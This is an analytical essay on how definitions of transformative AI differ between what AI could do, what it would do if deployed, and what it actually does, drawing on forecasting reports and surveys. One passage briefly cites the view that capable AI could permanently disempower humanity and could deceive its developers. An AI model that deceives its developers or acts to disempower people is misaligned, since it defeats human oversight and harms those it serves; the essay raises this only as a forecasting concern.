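# Technically possible versus actually deployed automation in definitions of transformative AI

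## What it means to say that AI has automated a task

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change in the world comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave the term this meaning at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Muehlhauser found that most newcomers misunderstood the definition, and explained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) that it refers to a far larger change than people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

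Forecasting transformative AI requires some test of whether it has arrived. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, treats the automation of a large share of human tasks as the usual indicator. But an AI system may be able to do a task for years before anyone uses it for that task, and authors differ on which stage they mean by automation. Some definitions depend on what AI could do, some on what effects it would have if people used it widely, and some only on the work it actually does.

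Forecasters make such a test precise by writing a forecasting question, which asks about a future event and is answered with a probability or a date. Its resolution criteria state what has to happen for the answer to be yes, and the decision on whether they were met is called the resolution. The resolution date is the day by which the question's author expects the answer to be clear. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a forecasting website, describe that date as often just a guess. They also recommend a check from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could look ahead and say for certain if the criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because two clairvoyants could see the same future and answer differently. A question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's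 annual GDP rankings before 2050 passes.

Loose wording can make it hard to tell whether a prediction has come true. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that as the deadline approached, nobody could say who had won. It was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", so an arbiter had to decide. "Automate" is at least as loose as either word, so predictions that use it could lead to similar disputes.

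### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as reconciling a month of bank records. The International Labour Organization's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007), which sets the organization's terms for labour statistics, defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or ought to perform. An occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. For example, the person who keeps a building firm's books has a job in the occupation of bookkeeping.

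The entry for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 28 tasks. Most are work that software handles, such as posting debits and credits, matching order forms with invoices, processing payroll and drawing up trial balances. But clerks also receive and bank cash and checks, file papers and answer the telephone, and 86% of respondents talk on the phone every day. An AI that reconciles bank records perfectly has automated one of the 28 tasks.

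Automating an occupation's tasks does not by itself eliminate the occupation. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* (2026), software has already taken over many of these clerks' tasks, yet the occupation still accounted for about 1.5 million jobs in 2025. The Bureau projects that employment will fall 6 percent by 2035 and that the remaining clerks will do more analysis and advising. So a claim that AI has automated bookkeeping may mean that it has automated a single task, most of a clerk's daily work, or the entire occupation.

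Forecasts for automating all tasks and all occupations can differ by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others were asked the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. The unit may not be the whole explanation, because the versions also differed in other ways. For example, respondents who got the occupation version first had to think about particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons. Adoption should not explain the gap, because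 both versions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The word "occupation" may still have made respondents think of employers and licences, but the survey cannot show whether it did.

### Automation and assistance

AI can also help with a task without automating it. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They classed a conversation as automation when Claude fulfilled a request with minimal human involvement, and as augmentation when the user was learning something or going back and forth with Claude on the work. By this definition, a clerk who uploads bank records, asks Claude to reconcile them and files the result has automated the task, while a clerk who does the reconciliation and then asks Claude to look for mistakes has used it for augmentation.

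Augmentation made up 57% of this use around the turn of 2025. For November 2025, Anthropic put it at 52%, against 45% for automation. Both figures cover only what happened within the conversations. Handa and colleagues could not see what users did with Claude's output, so a clerk may have discarded the reconciliation and started again.

In its report on use in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) estimated that in about 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had been performed using Claude. This does not mean that AI had automated half of all jobs, because the estimate includes assistance, and a job could count even if Claude had never been used for three quarters of its tasks. A task can also count after little use. In the 2025 study, fifteen conversations from at least five accounts were enough.

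### One bookkeeping system, three answers

Suppose a company offers an AI system that keeps a firm's books as accurately as a human clerk for a tenth of a clerk's pay, or about $5,070 a year based on the occupation's median pay of $50,670 in May 2025. Trials show that the system could do well over half of the work that American bookkeeping clerks now do, though it cannot carry cash to the bank. No firm has bought it. Whether AI has automated bookkeeping depends on the clause, the wording in a definition or forecasting question that specifies what has to be true.

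A *feasibility clause* holds as soon as AI could do the work, whether or not anyone uses it. For example, a system with no customers could still satisfy the clause "AI can do at least half the work of US bookkeeping clerks, at no more than their cost."

A *conditional-deployment clause* holds when AI would have a stated effect if people used it wherever it was profitable. For example, the clause might read "AI would halve the number of US bookkeeping clerks if every firm that could save money with it did so." No firm has the system, so whoever rules on the question must reason about a *counterfactual*, a situation that has not occurred. At a tenth of the price, firms would presumably let many clerks go. They would keep some to handle cash and answer the telephone, and a few firms might spend the savings on more detailed accounts, which would create more work. The answer is probably yes, but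 this is an estimate, and careful judges could disagree. The answer also depends heavily on which effect the clause specifies. If it required a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, the answer would be no, because replacing all 1.5 million clerks would fall far short of that.

An *adoption clause* is true only when AI is observably doing the work in the economy. "AI does at least half the work that US bookkeeping clerks did in 2025" is false here and stays false, however good the system becomes, until firms start using it.

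Real cases are less stark than this one, but the gap between ability and use does show up in data. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) describes technical capability, available tools and actual use as roughly nested layers: developers do not build every capability into a tool, and workers do not take up every tool. In a study of labour markets, Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks for which people were using Claude at work. For computer and mathematical occupations the theoretical share was 94%, and Claude covered 33%. (The lower figure leaves out other companies' products.)

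The words "at no more than their cost" in the feasibility clause are a *cost condition*, which requires AI to do the work at or below a stated cost, usually that of a human worker. The system easily meets this condition at $5,070. If it cost $80,000, it would fail despite having the same abilities, though it would still satisfy a feasibility clause with no cost condition. Adoption clauses have less need of a cost condition because buyers consider the price before adopting a system.

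Deciding which costs to count is harder than the example suggests. A firm may also have to pay for integration work, meaning the engineering, training and reorganisation needed before AI can do a task in a real workplace. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which thousands of workers evaluated AI on tasks from the labour market, measures capability but not whether deployment would be profitable. It cautions that some tasks may be infeasible to automate in practice because supplying an AI with the information it needs is too difficult, too expensive or restricted by rules.

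### The two dates and the lag between them

Suppose the system in the example first satisfies the feasibility clause in March 2028. That is the *feasibility date*. A few firms buy the system in 2030, but most wait, and AI first does half of the work in March 2036. That is the *deployment date*, when an adoption clause with the same threshold becomes true. The *deployment lag* is the time from the feasibility date to the deployment date, which here is eight years.

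The lag between the feasibility and deployment dates has to be measured using the same threshold for both. The time from when AI could do half the work to when it does nine tenths of it reflects both the lag and the higher threshold. The first sale in 2030 marks neither date. If too few firms ever adopt the system, there is no deployment date. The conditional-deployment clause about halving the number of clerks would probably come true close to the feasibility date, because it doesn't require anyone to buy the system.

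The eight-year delay is hypothetical, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some idea of real delays. AI coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Liability, slow organisations and limited supply can lengthen delays in other fields.

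### When forecasters only seem to disagree

Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Tom, both expect everything in that story to happen on those dates. When asked when AI will automate bookkeeping, Ines answers 2028 because she takes the question to be about what AI can do, while Tom answers 2036 because he takes it to be about what firms do. A reader who sees only the two years will wrongly take Tom for a sceptic about AI, although he and Ines agree on every fact. Convergence Analysis likewise distinguishes the date transformative AI is developed from the date it transforms society. The term has been ambiguous in this way from early on. Karnofsky offered one definition that requires AI to precipitate a transition and another that AI can satisfy just by being capable of certain work, and noted that neither strictly implies the other.

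The opposite mistake, taking matching forecasts for agreement, is harder to spot. Suppose Ines and Tom had both answered 2036, but she was asked when the automation would be feasible and he was asked when it would be adopted. Unless Tom thinks firms will switch over at once, he must expect the technology before she does.

Some disagreement about adoption is real. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "slow diffusion" camp, whose members expect approvals, liability and organisational change to delay adoption whatever AI can do. Proponents of rapid diffusion reply that sufficiently advanced systems might learn on the job and remove obstacles to their own deployment. People from the two camps could agree on when AI will be able to do bookkeeping and still disagree by many years about when it will be deployed. That dispute is mostly about firms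 and regulators, but the case for rapid diffusion also depends on what future systems will be able to do.

The date a reader needs depends on the decision. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* (2025) notes that the effect of very capable AI on jobs and wages depends partly on adoption rates and regulatory barriers, so a labour ministry that plans to retrain bookkeepers needs the deployment date. If it uses Ines's 2028, it will plan for the main wave of redundancies eight years too soon. An official drafting rules for software that can run a company's accounts without supervision needs the feasibility date. If the official uses Tom's 2036, the rules will be ready eight years after such software first becomes available.

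## Reading a definition: could, would if deployed, or has been

Few definitions of transformative AI specify whether they concern the feasibility date or the deployment date, but the wording, especially the main verb, usually indicates which. "Can", "could" and "is capable of" describe an ability and suggest a feasibility clause, while "precipitates", "causes" and "has replaced" describe events and suggest an adoption clause. An "if" can change that reading. For example, "AI would cause mass redundancies among bookkeepers if every firm used it" does not require any actual redundancies, even though "cause" describes an event. Any wording about cost determines how the AI's cost must compare with a human worker's. A bookkeeping system that costs $55,000 a year, slightly more than the median clerk's pay, would meet a requirement of "similar cost" but not one of "cheaper".

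### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky's 2016 post contains a broad definition and a detailed one. The broad one, in which AI "precipitates" a transition, requires adoption, because a system left unused in a laboratory would not set off a transition. However, the point at which this definition is met is hard to date. A transition on that scale could take decades, so people might agree only long afterwards on which system started it and when.

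Karnofsky thought the broad definition left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a detailed one, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways.

The most concrete criterion concerns jobs and wages. AI qualifies if it can perform, unaided and "for costs in the same range" as employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide, for over half of the world's wages, or for both. This criterion requires feasibility, with a condition on cost. The reference to 2016 keeps the set of tasks fixed as jobs change. The choice between jobs and wages matters because pay varies so much between countries and occupations. The tasks behind most of the world's jobs could account for well under half of its wages, and AI that could do only those tasks would still qualify.

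AI can also qualify by being capable of everything that human scientists do in developing some new technology, if people ultimately credit that technology as the main driver of a transition. This definition combines an ability with a later event, so even if AI had the ability in 2030, nobody could confirm that it had met the definition until the technology had changed the world. Karnofsky pointed out that systems able to do the research unaided would still count if they worked alongside human scientists, which might make progress faster.

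The remaining possibility is surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that becomes "sufficiently advanced to be" the main driver of a transition. The quoted phrase could mean that the technology is the main driver or only that it could be, so anyone judging whether the definition is met would have to choose a reading.

Karnofsky expected that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the broad one too, but AI could meet either without the other. Suppose AI could do the work behind 60% of the world's wages at the same cost as human workers, but every government banned it. It would meet only the detailed definition. Now suppose AI helped human scientists develop cheap fusion power, which transformed the economy, but could never have done the research without them. People could fairly say that AI had precipitated a transition, but it would not meet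 the detailed definition, because it could not do the scientists' work unaided and fusion is not an AI technology.

The difference affects how to read the post's forecast. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and said that the post's predictions used the detailed definition where detail mattered. The forecast is therefore mainly about what AI will be able to do by 2036. If AI could do most of the world's work by then but hardly anyone had adopted it, the forecast event would still have happened.

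### Cotra's condition

Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution in a 2020 report on when to expect transformative AI. The world economy grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and by about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Cotra therefore defined transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so this would mean annual growth of 20–30%. At 20%, the economy would more than double in four years.

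The assumption about use makes this a conditional-deployment clause, although "causes" would normally indicate an adoption clause. Cotra explained the reason for the assumption in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Developers might use such systems to gain a military advantage instead of selling them on the open market, in which case the full growth might never appear. By this definition, an army that kept the software to itself could have transformative AI while the world economy went on growing at 3% a year, so ordinary growth figures cannot show that the definition is unmet.

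The word "profitable" sets a cost condition without naming a price. An AI system that cost more than the staff it replaced would add nothing under this clause unless it also did better or faster work, on the assumption that firms would not use it. But applying the clause requires estimating how the whole world economy would respond to software that few people may have used, which is far harder than comparing one system's price with a clerk's salary.

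Cotra's best-known date also refers to something narrower than the definition. The 2020 report gave a 50% chance that by 2050 enough computing power would be available to train an AI model that runs on about as much computation as a human brain. Cotra used this as a stand-in for transformative AI. The date could in principle be an upper bound, since developers might find a more efficient route, but Cotra treated it as a median because similar forecasts have tended to be too optimistic about the pace of AI.

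By the time of the Future of Life Institute interview, the median had moved to about 2040. The biggest reason was that Cotra no longer thought AI would have to learn new things as efficiently as people do. A system that had seen far more code than any human programmer might be able to do software engineering, speed up AI research and set off the larger change. "I lowered my bar for what transformative even means," Cotra said. Some of the ten-year shift therefore came from a change in the abilities Cotra thought AI would need, and a reader who saw only the two dates could mistake all of it for faster technical progress.

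### Davidson's "readily"

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Cognitive work here includes anything a person could in principle do remotely and anything the brain does, including the thinking involved in plumbing. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020.

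In Davidson's sense, AI can "readily" perform a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the necessary integration work and they could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. This definition concerns what is feasible, since nobody has to begin the work, but it is stricter than a plain "can". If connecting a bookkeeping system to a typical firm's records took eighteen months, AI could do the bookkeeping but could not readily do it. For AI to readily *automate* tasks, Davidson also requires enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who now does them.

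In their survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count each of 39 specific tasks as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. A system that no laboratory had yet built could therefore count as feasible in the survey, but it would fail Davidson's test, which allows a year for putting existing AI to use.

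Davidson considered measuring AI's progress by economic growth, which is easy to measure, for example as the time it takes annual GDP growth to rise from 5% to 30%. But he worried that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks kept its effect on GDP small or delayed it for years, so the report uses the share of cognitive tasks AI can do. In its main simulations, AI takes a median of about three years to go from being able to do 20% of these tasks to being able to do all of them. Because the model leaves out delays between developing AI and deploying it, this figure is the time between two levels of technical feasibility, not a forecast of how quickly firms would hand over the work.

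The report uses more than one kind of clause. Davidson also describes the 20% threshold with a conditional-deployment clause, as AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP if organisations deployed it wherever that was profitable. (World GDP is about $100 trillion, around half of it goes to workers, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.) Elsewhere, Davidson cites estimates that the AI market was worth $10–100 billion as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. That conclusion may well have been correct in 2023, but Davidson infers ability from use. This works only if firms quickly buy whatever would be profitable, since slow adoption would keep the market small however much AI could do.

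### Potential and deployment

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, contains the most explicit defence of feasibility wording. One of its six principles for defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". The researchers argue that a system should count as AGI once it has demonstrated that it can do the required tasks well enough, even if nobody has released it. Under this principle, a definition can require that AI be capable of replacing a given amount of labour, but not that it has already done so.

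Their reason is that laws, social attitudes, and ethical and safety concerns can all keep a capable system out of use, and Morris and colleagues did not want a measure of AI's abilities to depend on them. Suppose two countries have the same bookkeeping system and one of them bans it. Under an adoption clause, AI would have automated bookkeeping in only one of them. That would be a sensible conclusion about the two labour markets, but a strange one about the system's intelligence.

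For the same reason, Morris and colleagues criticised the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They welcomed its focus on performance but thought that economic value implied deployment, since a system creates that value only when people use it. But "economically valuable" may only describe the work, in which case a system could outperform humans at it in a trial. "Outperform" fits both readings, so a judge who had to rule on the definition would need to know which one OpenAI meant.

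Morris and colleagues proposed several levels of AGI. At the "Competent" level, a system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The levels don't depend on cost, so a system that matched a bookkeeper at a hundred times the price would count as much as a cheap one.

The table below classifies these definitions, along with the two questions about human-level AI from the survey by Grace and colleagues.

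| Definition | Main wording | What the "if" supposes | Cost wording | Type of clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, broad | AI "precipitates" a transition like the industrial revolution | No "if" | None | Adoption |
| Karnofsky, detailed: jobs and wages | AI is "capable of" the tasks behind most jobs or over half of wages | No "if" | In the same range as employing people | Feasibility |
| Karnofsky, detailed: science | AI is "capable of" all that scientists do to develop a technology that goes on to drive a transition | No "if" | None | Feasibility, plus an observed outcome |
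| Karnofsky, detailed: AI technology | A technology becomes "sufficiently advanced to be" the main driver of a transition | No "if" | None | Unclear |
| Cotra | Software "causes" a tenfold acceleration in world growth | People use it wherever that is profitable | Use must be profitable | Conditional-deployment |
| Davidson, tasks | AI could "readily" perform a share of cognitive tasks | Organisations make integration a priority | Integration must be profitable | Feasibility |
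| Davidson, output | AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP | Organisations deploy it wherever that is profitable | Deployment must be profitable | Conditional-deployment |
| Morris and colleagues | A system "can perform" the required tasks | No "if" | None | Feasibility |
| OpenAI's charter | Systems "outperform humans" at most economically valuable work | No "if" | None | Unclear |
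| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines "can accomplish" every task | No "if" | More cheaply than human workers | Feasibility |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines "could be built" to do any occupation | No "if" | More cheaply than human workers | Feasibility |

### Why 2047 and 2116 do not give the deployment lag

In the last two rows of the table, Grace and colleagues report 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. These are easy to misread as a feasibility date and a deployment date, which would put the deployment lag at 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* encourages this misreading by saying that the question about occupations "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

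Neither version of the question required adoption, so both years refer to when automation becomes feasible. Both versions told respondents to think about feasibility and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The version about occupations counted an occupation once machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. Taken literally, this is even further from adoption than the "can accomplish" of the version about tasks, because the machines need not have been built.

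Earlier waves of the survey also make it implausible that the gap measures the deployment lag. The two dates were 75 years apart in 2016 (2061 and 2136) and 104 years apart in 2022 (2060 and 2164). If the gap measured the lag, researchers would have added 29 years to their estimate of how long society needs to adopt AI between 2016 and 2022, then cut 35 years from it in the next survey. No respondent to the 2023 survey gave both dates, because 1,714 people answered the version about tasks and a separate group of 774 answered the one about occupations.

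The survey's results are sensitive to how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. Both groups were asked when machines could do every task, but the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years for those who named a year and in 34 years for those who gave probabilities. The task question also included an assumption that the occupation question did not, that science would continue without major disruption.

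Even if some people ignored the instruction to think about feasibility, the 69 years would not estimate the lag, because the 2116 figure would mix their deployment dates with everyone else's feasibility dates in unknown proportions.

These forecasts are also out of date. AI Impacts, the research group that organises the survey, has since run another wave, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted in 2023 took part. In the group's *FAQ* on its methods, Grace recommends treating all such forecasts as rough estimates.

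Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group that gave much earlier dates for the same milestone. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. The survey by Grace and colleagues covered people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, whereas most of this group were early in their careers or had no professional or academic experience of AI. Three quarters of the group also thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Because the two groups differ so much, the earlier dates don't show that researchers in general have moved their forecasts from 2047 to 2030.

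### Ability or use

The best argument for a feasibility clause is that AI could become dangerous, or give someone great power, before many people use it. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson writes that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, there would very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. Slow adoption by businesses would not reduce that danger, which would depend on what the AI could do. Cotra's example of developers who seek a military advantage is similar. A government that waited for AI to meet an adoption clause might learn of such a system only after someone had used it.

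This argument supports tracking what AI can do, but it does not establish that the share of human work AI can do is the right measure to track. Davidson acknowledges that the model can forecast when AI could do 30% of research and development, but not when AI will be better than any human at persuasion or deception. Davidson thinks the two are plausibly correlated. But an AI that could deceive its developers might arrive well before or well after one that could do half the world's jobs.

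The case for adoption clauses is that people can check them, because employment, spending and growth appear in official statistics. It is much harder to establish what AI could do if someone tried, and Davidson concedes that the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform would be difficult to measure in practice. Actual use is also a demanding test of what AI can do. A company that sells bookkeeping software has an incentive to say it can replace a clerk, but a firm that dismisses its clerk and relies on the software will soon learn whether it can.

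People who want an observable test of a forecast about feasibility sometimes test adoption instead. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A sceptic replies that employment in those jobs should then be collapsing, and offers a bet in which the forecaster wins $3,000 if it collapses by the end of 2027 and loses $1,000 if it does not. Those odds are fair for something with a 25% chance, but the forecast was not about employment. If AI reached that level in November 2027, the forecaster would be right and would still almost certainly lose $1,000, because few employers could reorganise in a month.

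The forecaster can reasonably turn down the bet, but the sceptic has a point too. If slow adoption can always explain weak employment effects, the forecaster needs to make the forecast testable by naming some other result that would show it to be wrong, such as AI failing a trial of representative jobs.

### The objection that the definitions are too vague

Karnofsky wrote a series of posts in 2021 about when someone would develop transformative AI. One critic replied that the question made little sense because nobody could say what would count.

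The critic mainly objected to the comparison with the industrial revolution. By one set of estimates, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840. Between 1940 and 2020, the age of the computer, it grew about thirtyfold, and the Soviet Union fell and China rose. One could therefore argue that existing software has precipitated a comparable transition, or that it has not, because software was only one of many causes of that growth. The definition does not specify how much of the transition AI has to cause.

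The critic also did not accept Cotra's growth threshold as a solution. If growth accelerated tenfold, people could still disagree about how much of the acceleration was due to software. The threshold would also leave out futures that many people who worry about AI would regard as transformative. For example, AI might permanently lock in humanity's values even if the world economy grew by only 1% a year for the next 150 years.

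Karnofsky agreed that the term was "quite vague" and unsuitable for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on precisely worded questions, but thought it pointed to something important and had not found a better way to do so. Karnofsky thought most people could get a pretty good idea of what was meant from Cotra's definition, which has a footnote allowing that AI could be transformative without GDP behaving as described. The critic was unconvinced and asked why a concept too vague for superforecasters was suitable for estimating a single year.

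This objection to the word "precipitates" seems right. Tetlock's clairvoyants could see everything that happened between 1940 and 2020 and still disagree about whether software had precipitated a transition. The objection is weaker against the other definitions. Thirtyfold growth over 80 years is only a little over 4% a year, so Cotra's 20–30% threshold clearly excludes the computer age. The jobs-and-wages clause in Karnofsky's 2016 post avoids the problem of causes because it depends on what AI is capable of, not on what AI has brought about. Its difficulties are in words such as "unaided" and "in the same range", which a question writer could replace with exact conditions.

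Karnofsky's defence is reasonable for a concept that helps a grant-maker decide what to study, but it is weaker for his forecasts. He gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060, and people who disagree about what would count as transformative AI could not use those numbers to find out who was right.

### Pooled forecasts

Some websites collect many people's forecasts in one chart and so treat them as answers to a single question. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* shows how the forecasts of fifteen people and organisations, including Cotra, changed between 2023 and April 2026. It gives their shared definition as "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". This is a feasibility clause with a strict cost condition, since AI must be cheaper than people as well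 as better and faster. FutureSearch admits in the accompanying post that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say some of the forecasters use this definition, and explains that the chart includes everyone whose definition seemed close enough to be informative.

The chart's labels add to the confusion. The definition requires that most cognitive labour "is automatable", the caption refers to when most of it "will be fully automated", and the title refers to the time until AI automates all of it. A reader who looks only at the caption will take the dates for deployment dates.

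The chart also cannot show whether a forecaster gives a later date because they expect slower technical progress or because the event they are forecasting also requires physical work, a lower price or actual use. An average of dates for different events would not be a forecast of any of them.

The chart is more informative about how each forecaster's dates have changed. According to FutureSearch, most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, several then moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. This pattern can be real even if forecasters define AGI differently, as long as each keeps the same definition. But Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040 in two years partly because Cotra had adopted a less demanding definition.

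## Fixing what a "could be done" clause supposes

A clause about what AI "could" do describes a situation that may never occur, so readers can't determine whether it is met until its author says how that situation may differ from the real one. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra recalled a panel whose moderator asked whether AGI was more likely than not by 2030, and defined it as "AIs that can do everything humans can do." Seven or eight people raised their hands, but Cotra did not. She thinks people have watered down the term AGI. The word "can" may also have divided the panel, because each member had to decide whether it covered robots nobody had built yet, or jobs the law reserves for people.

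The clause "AI can do at least half the work of US bookkeeping clerks, at no more than their cost" leaves the same things unspecified. Whoever writes it has to make six choices before two people who agree on the facts can be expected to agree on whether it is true.

### How much setting up to allow

A "could be done" clause needs a limit on integration time, such as Davidson's one year. Allowing no integration work would exclude a bookkeeping system that took an afternoon to install, while allowing any amount would make the clause true far too early, because with enough engineers and years a firm could automate much of its bookkeeping with very old software. If connecting the system to a typical firm's records takes nine months, AI can do the work under a one-year limit but not under a six-month one. It also matters whether the limit applies to one firm or to all of them, because one firm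 might finish in nine months, but a whole country of firms starting on the same day would run out of engineers.

Some systems also improve once people use them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that products like self-driving cars have to meet failures in real conditions to learn from them. A bookkeeping system might likewise make too many mistakes at first and become reliable after a year of handling real accounts. It would satisfy the clause only if the clause allows for that year of use as well as installation.

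Cotra ran into this problem with one of her own forecasts. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 or so guests. She limited the computing budget to roughly what a person would charge, but didn't limit the effort spent setting up the system. When she scored the forecast that August, in *Hurtling through 2026*, she thought AI might manage a party if someone worked harder on the surrounding software, and spent more on computing, than anyone would want to for a birthday. She marked the result "unclear".

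### Existing or merely buildable

Judges can test a system that exists, but if the clause only requires that someone could build one, they have to rely on an engineering estimate. However, requiring an existing system lets a developer postpone the answer by leaving the last step undone, which is a serious flaw if the clause is meant to give early warning.

Grace and colleagues accepted anything a leading laboratory could implement within a year. A government might want a looser test. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) asks how to tell whether AGI has become "sprintable", meaning close enough for a state to finish with a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. It offers six indicators, which it describes as rough.

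Suppose nobody has built an AI bookkeeping system, but a leading laboratory could adapt an existing model to do the job in ten months. AI can then do bookkeeping by the survey's standard, but not by a standard that requires the system to exist. If building the system would instead take a government three years and billions of dollars, AI can do bookkeeping only by the Manhattan Project standard.

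### Whether humans may help

The survey asked about "unaided" machines. This stops a developer from crediting a machine with work that people did, but it is a stricter standard than we apply to human workers, since a clerk who asks the manager about a strange invoice is still doing the firm's bookkeeping.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction". In the previous six months, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. FutureSearch (2026) was forecasting a similar milestone that required an "autonomous" system. After the announcement it put the probability at 43%, mainly because it was unclear whether a system that works under direction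 qualifies.

A similar dispute arose in mathematics. Cotra had given a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software confirmed. But several people told her that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the papers alone. So AI had passed only if a human was allowed to do the writing. Cotra called the result ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

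A clause can avoid such disputes by allowing a stated amount of human help, such as one hour of a person's time for every ten hours of work. The number of hours can still understate how much the system depends on people. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, so the rest of the work may stall without a few hours of human judgement.

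### Whether the law still applies

Suppose a state requires a licensed human to check every entry in a firm's accounts. A "could be done" clause can be true there if it ignores this law, but is probably false if it takes the law into account. Morris and colleagues' argument for ignoring the law is that a ban does not make a system less able. The reason to take it into account is that a firm planning next year's staffing has to obey it.

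Setting aside all law would go too far, especially in a conditional-deployment clause. If nobody could sue over wrong accounts, firms might find it profitable to use a very careless system. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) keeps "business as usual" regulation in its forecasts of AI milestones but mostly leaves out aggressive attempts to slow AI down, though its author adds that this may be a mistake. A clause that keeps the law should specify which year's law applies, since a legislature could repeal the checking requirement before the resolution date.

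### Work where being human is part of the service

Customers sometimes pay partly for a service to come from a person. Many people would want a human beside them in a hospice, and readers value a war memoir partly because its author lived through the war. An AI that produced the same words might therefore not be providing the same service.

The survey by Grace and colleagues set aside any respect in which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", as in jury service. The task itself still counts, so an AI would have to weigh testimony better than a human juror, although no court would have to accept it as a juror. If the survey had excluded jury service entirely, an AI that was very bad at weighing testimony could still have passed.

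The same choice can determine whether the bookkeeping clause is true. Suppose the system can handle the records, which take 45% of clerks' hours, and the telephone calls, which take another 15%, but clients hang up when they hear an AI. The clause is true if it ignores the clients' preference, because the system can then do 60% of the work, but false if the preference counts, because the system can then do only 45%.

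Ignoring the preference makes sense in a measure of ability, since the system handles the calls equally well whether or not clients like it. But a labour ministry should count the preference, because AI could meet the survey's definition while millions of people still earned a living as carers, performers and priests.

The word "intrinsically" is hard to apply. A patient may refuse an AI therapist because they expect bad advice, an objection that would fade if the advice were good. Another may want to talk to someone who has also lost a parent, which better advice wouldn't change. Only the second preference gives humans an intrinsic advantage, but both patients book a human therapist, so their bookings can't show how much demand for human therapists would remain if AI improved.

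### Which year's tasks to count

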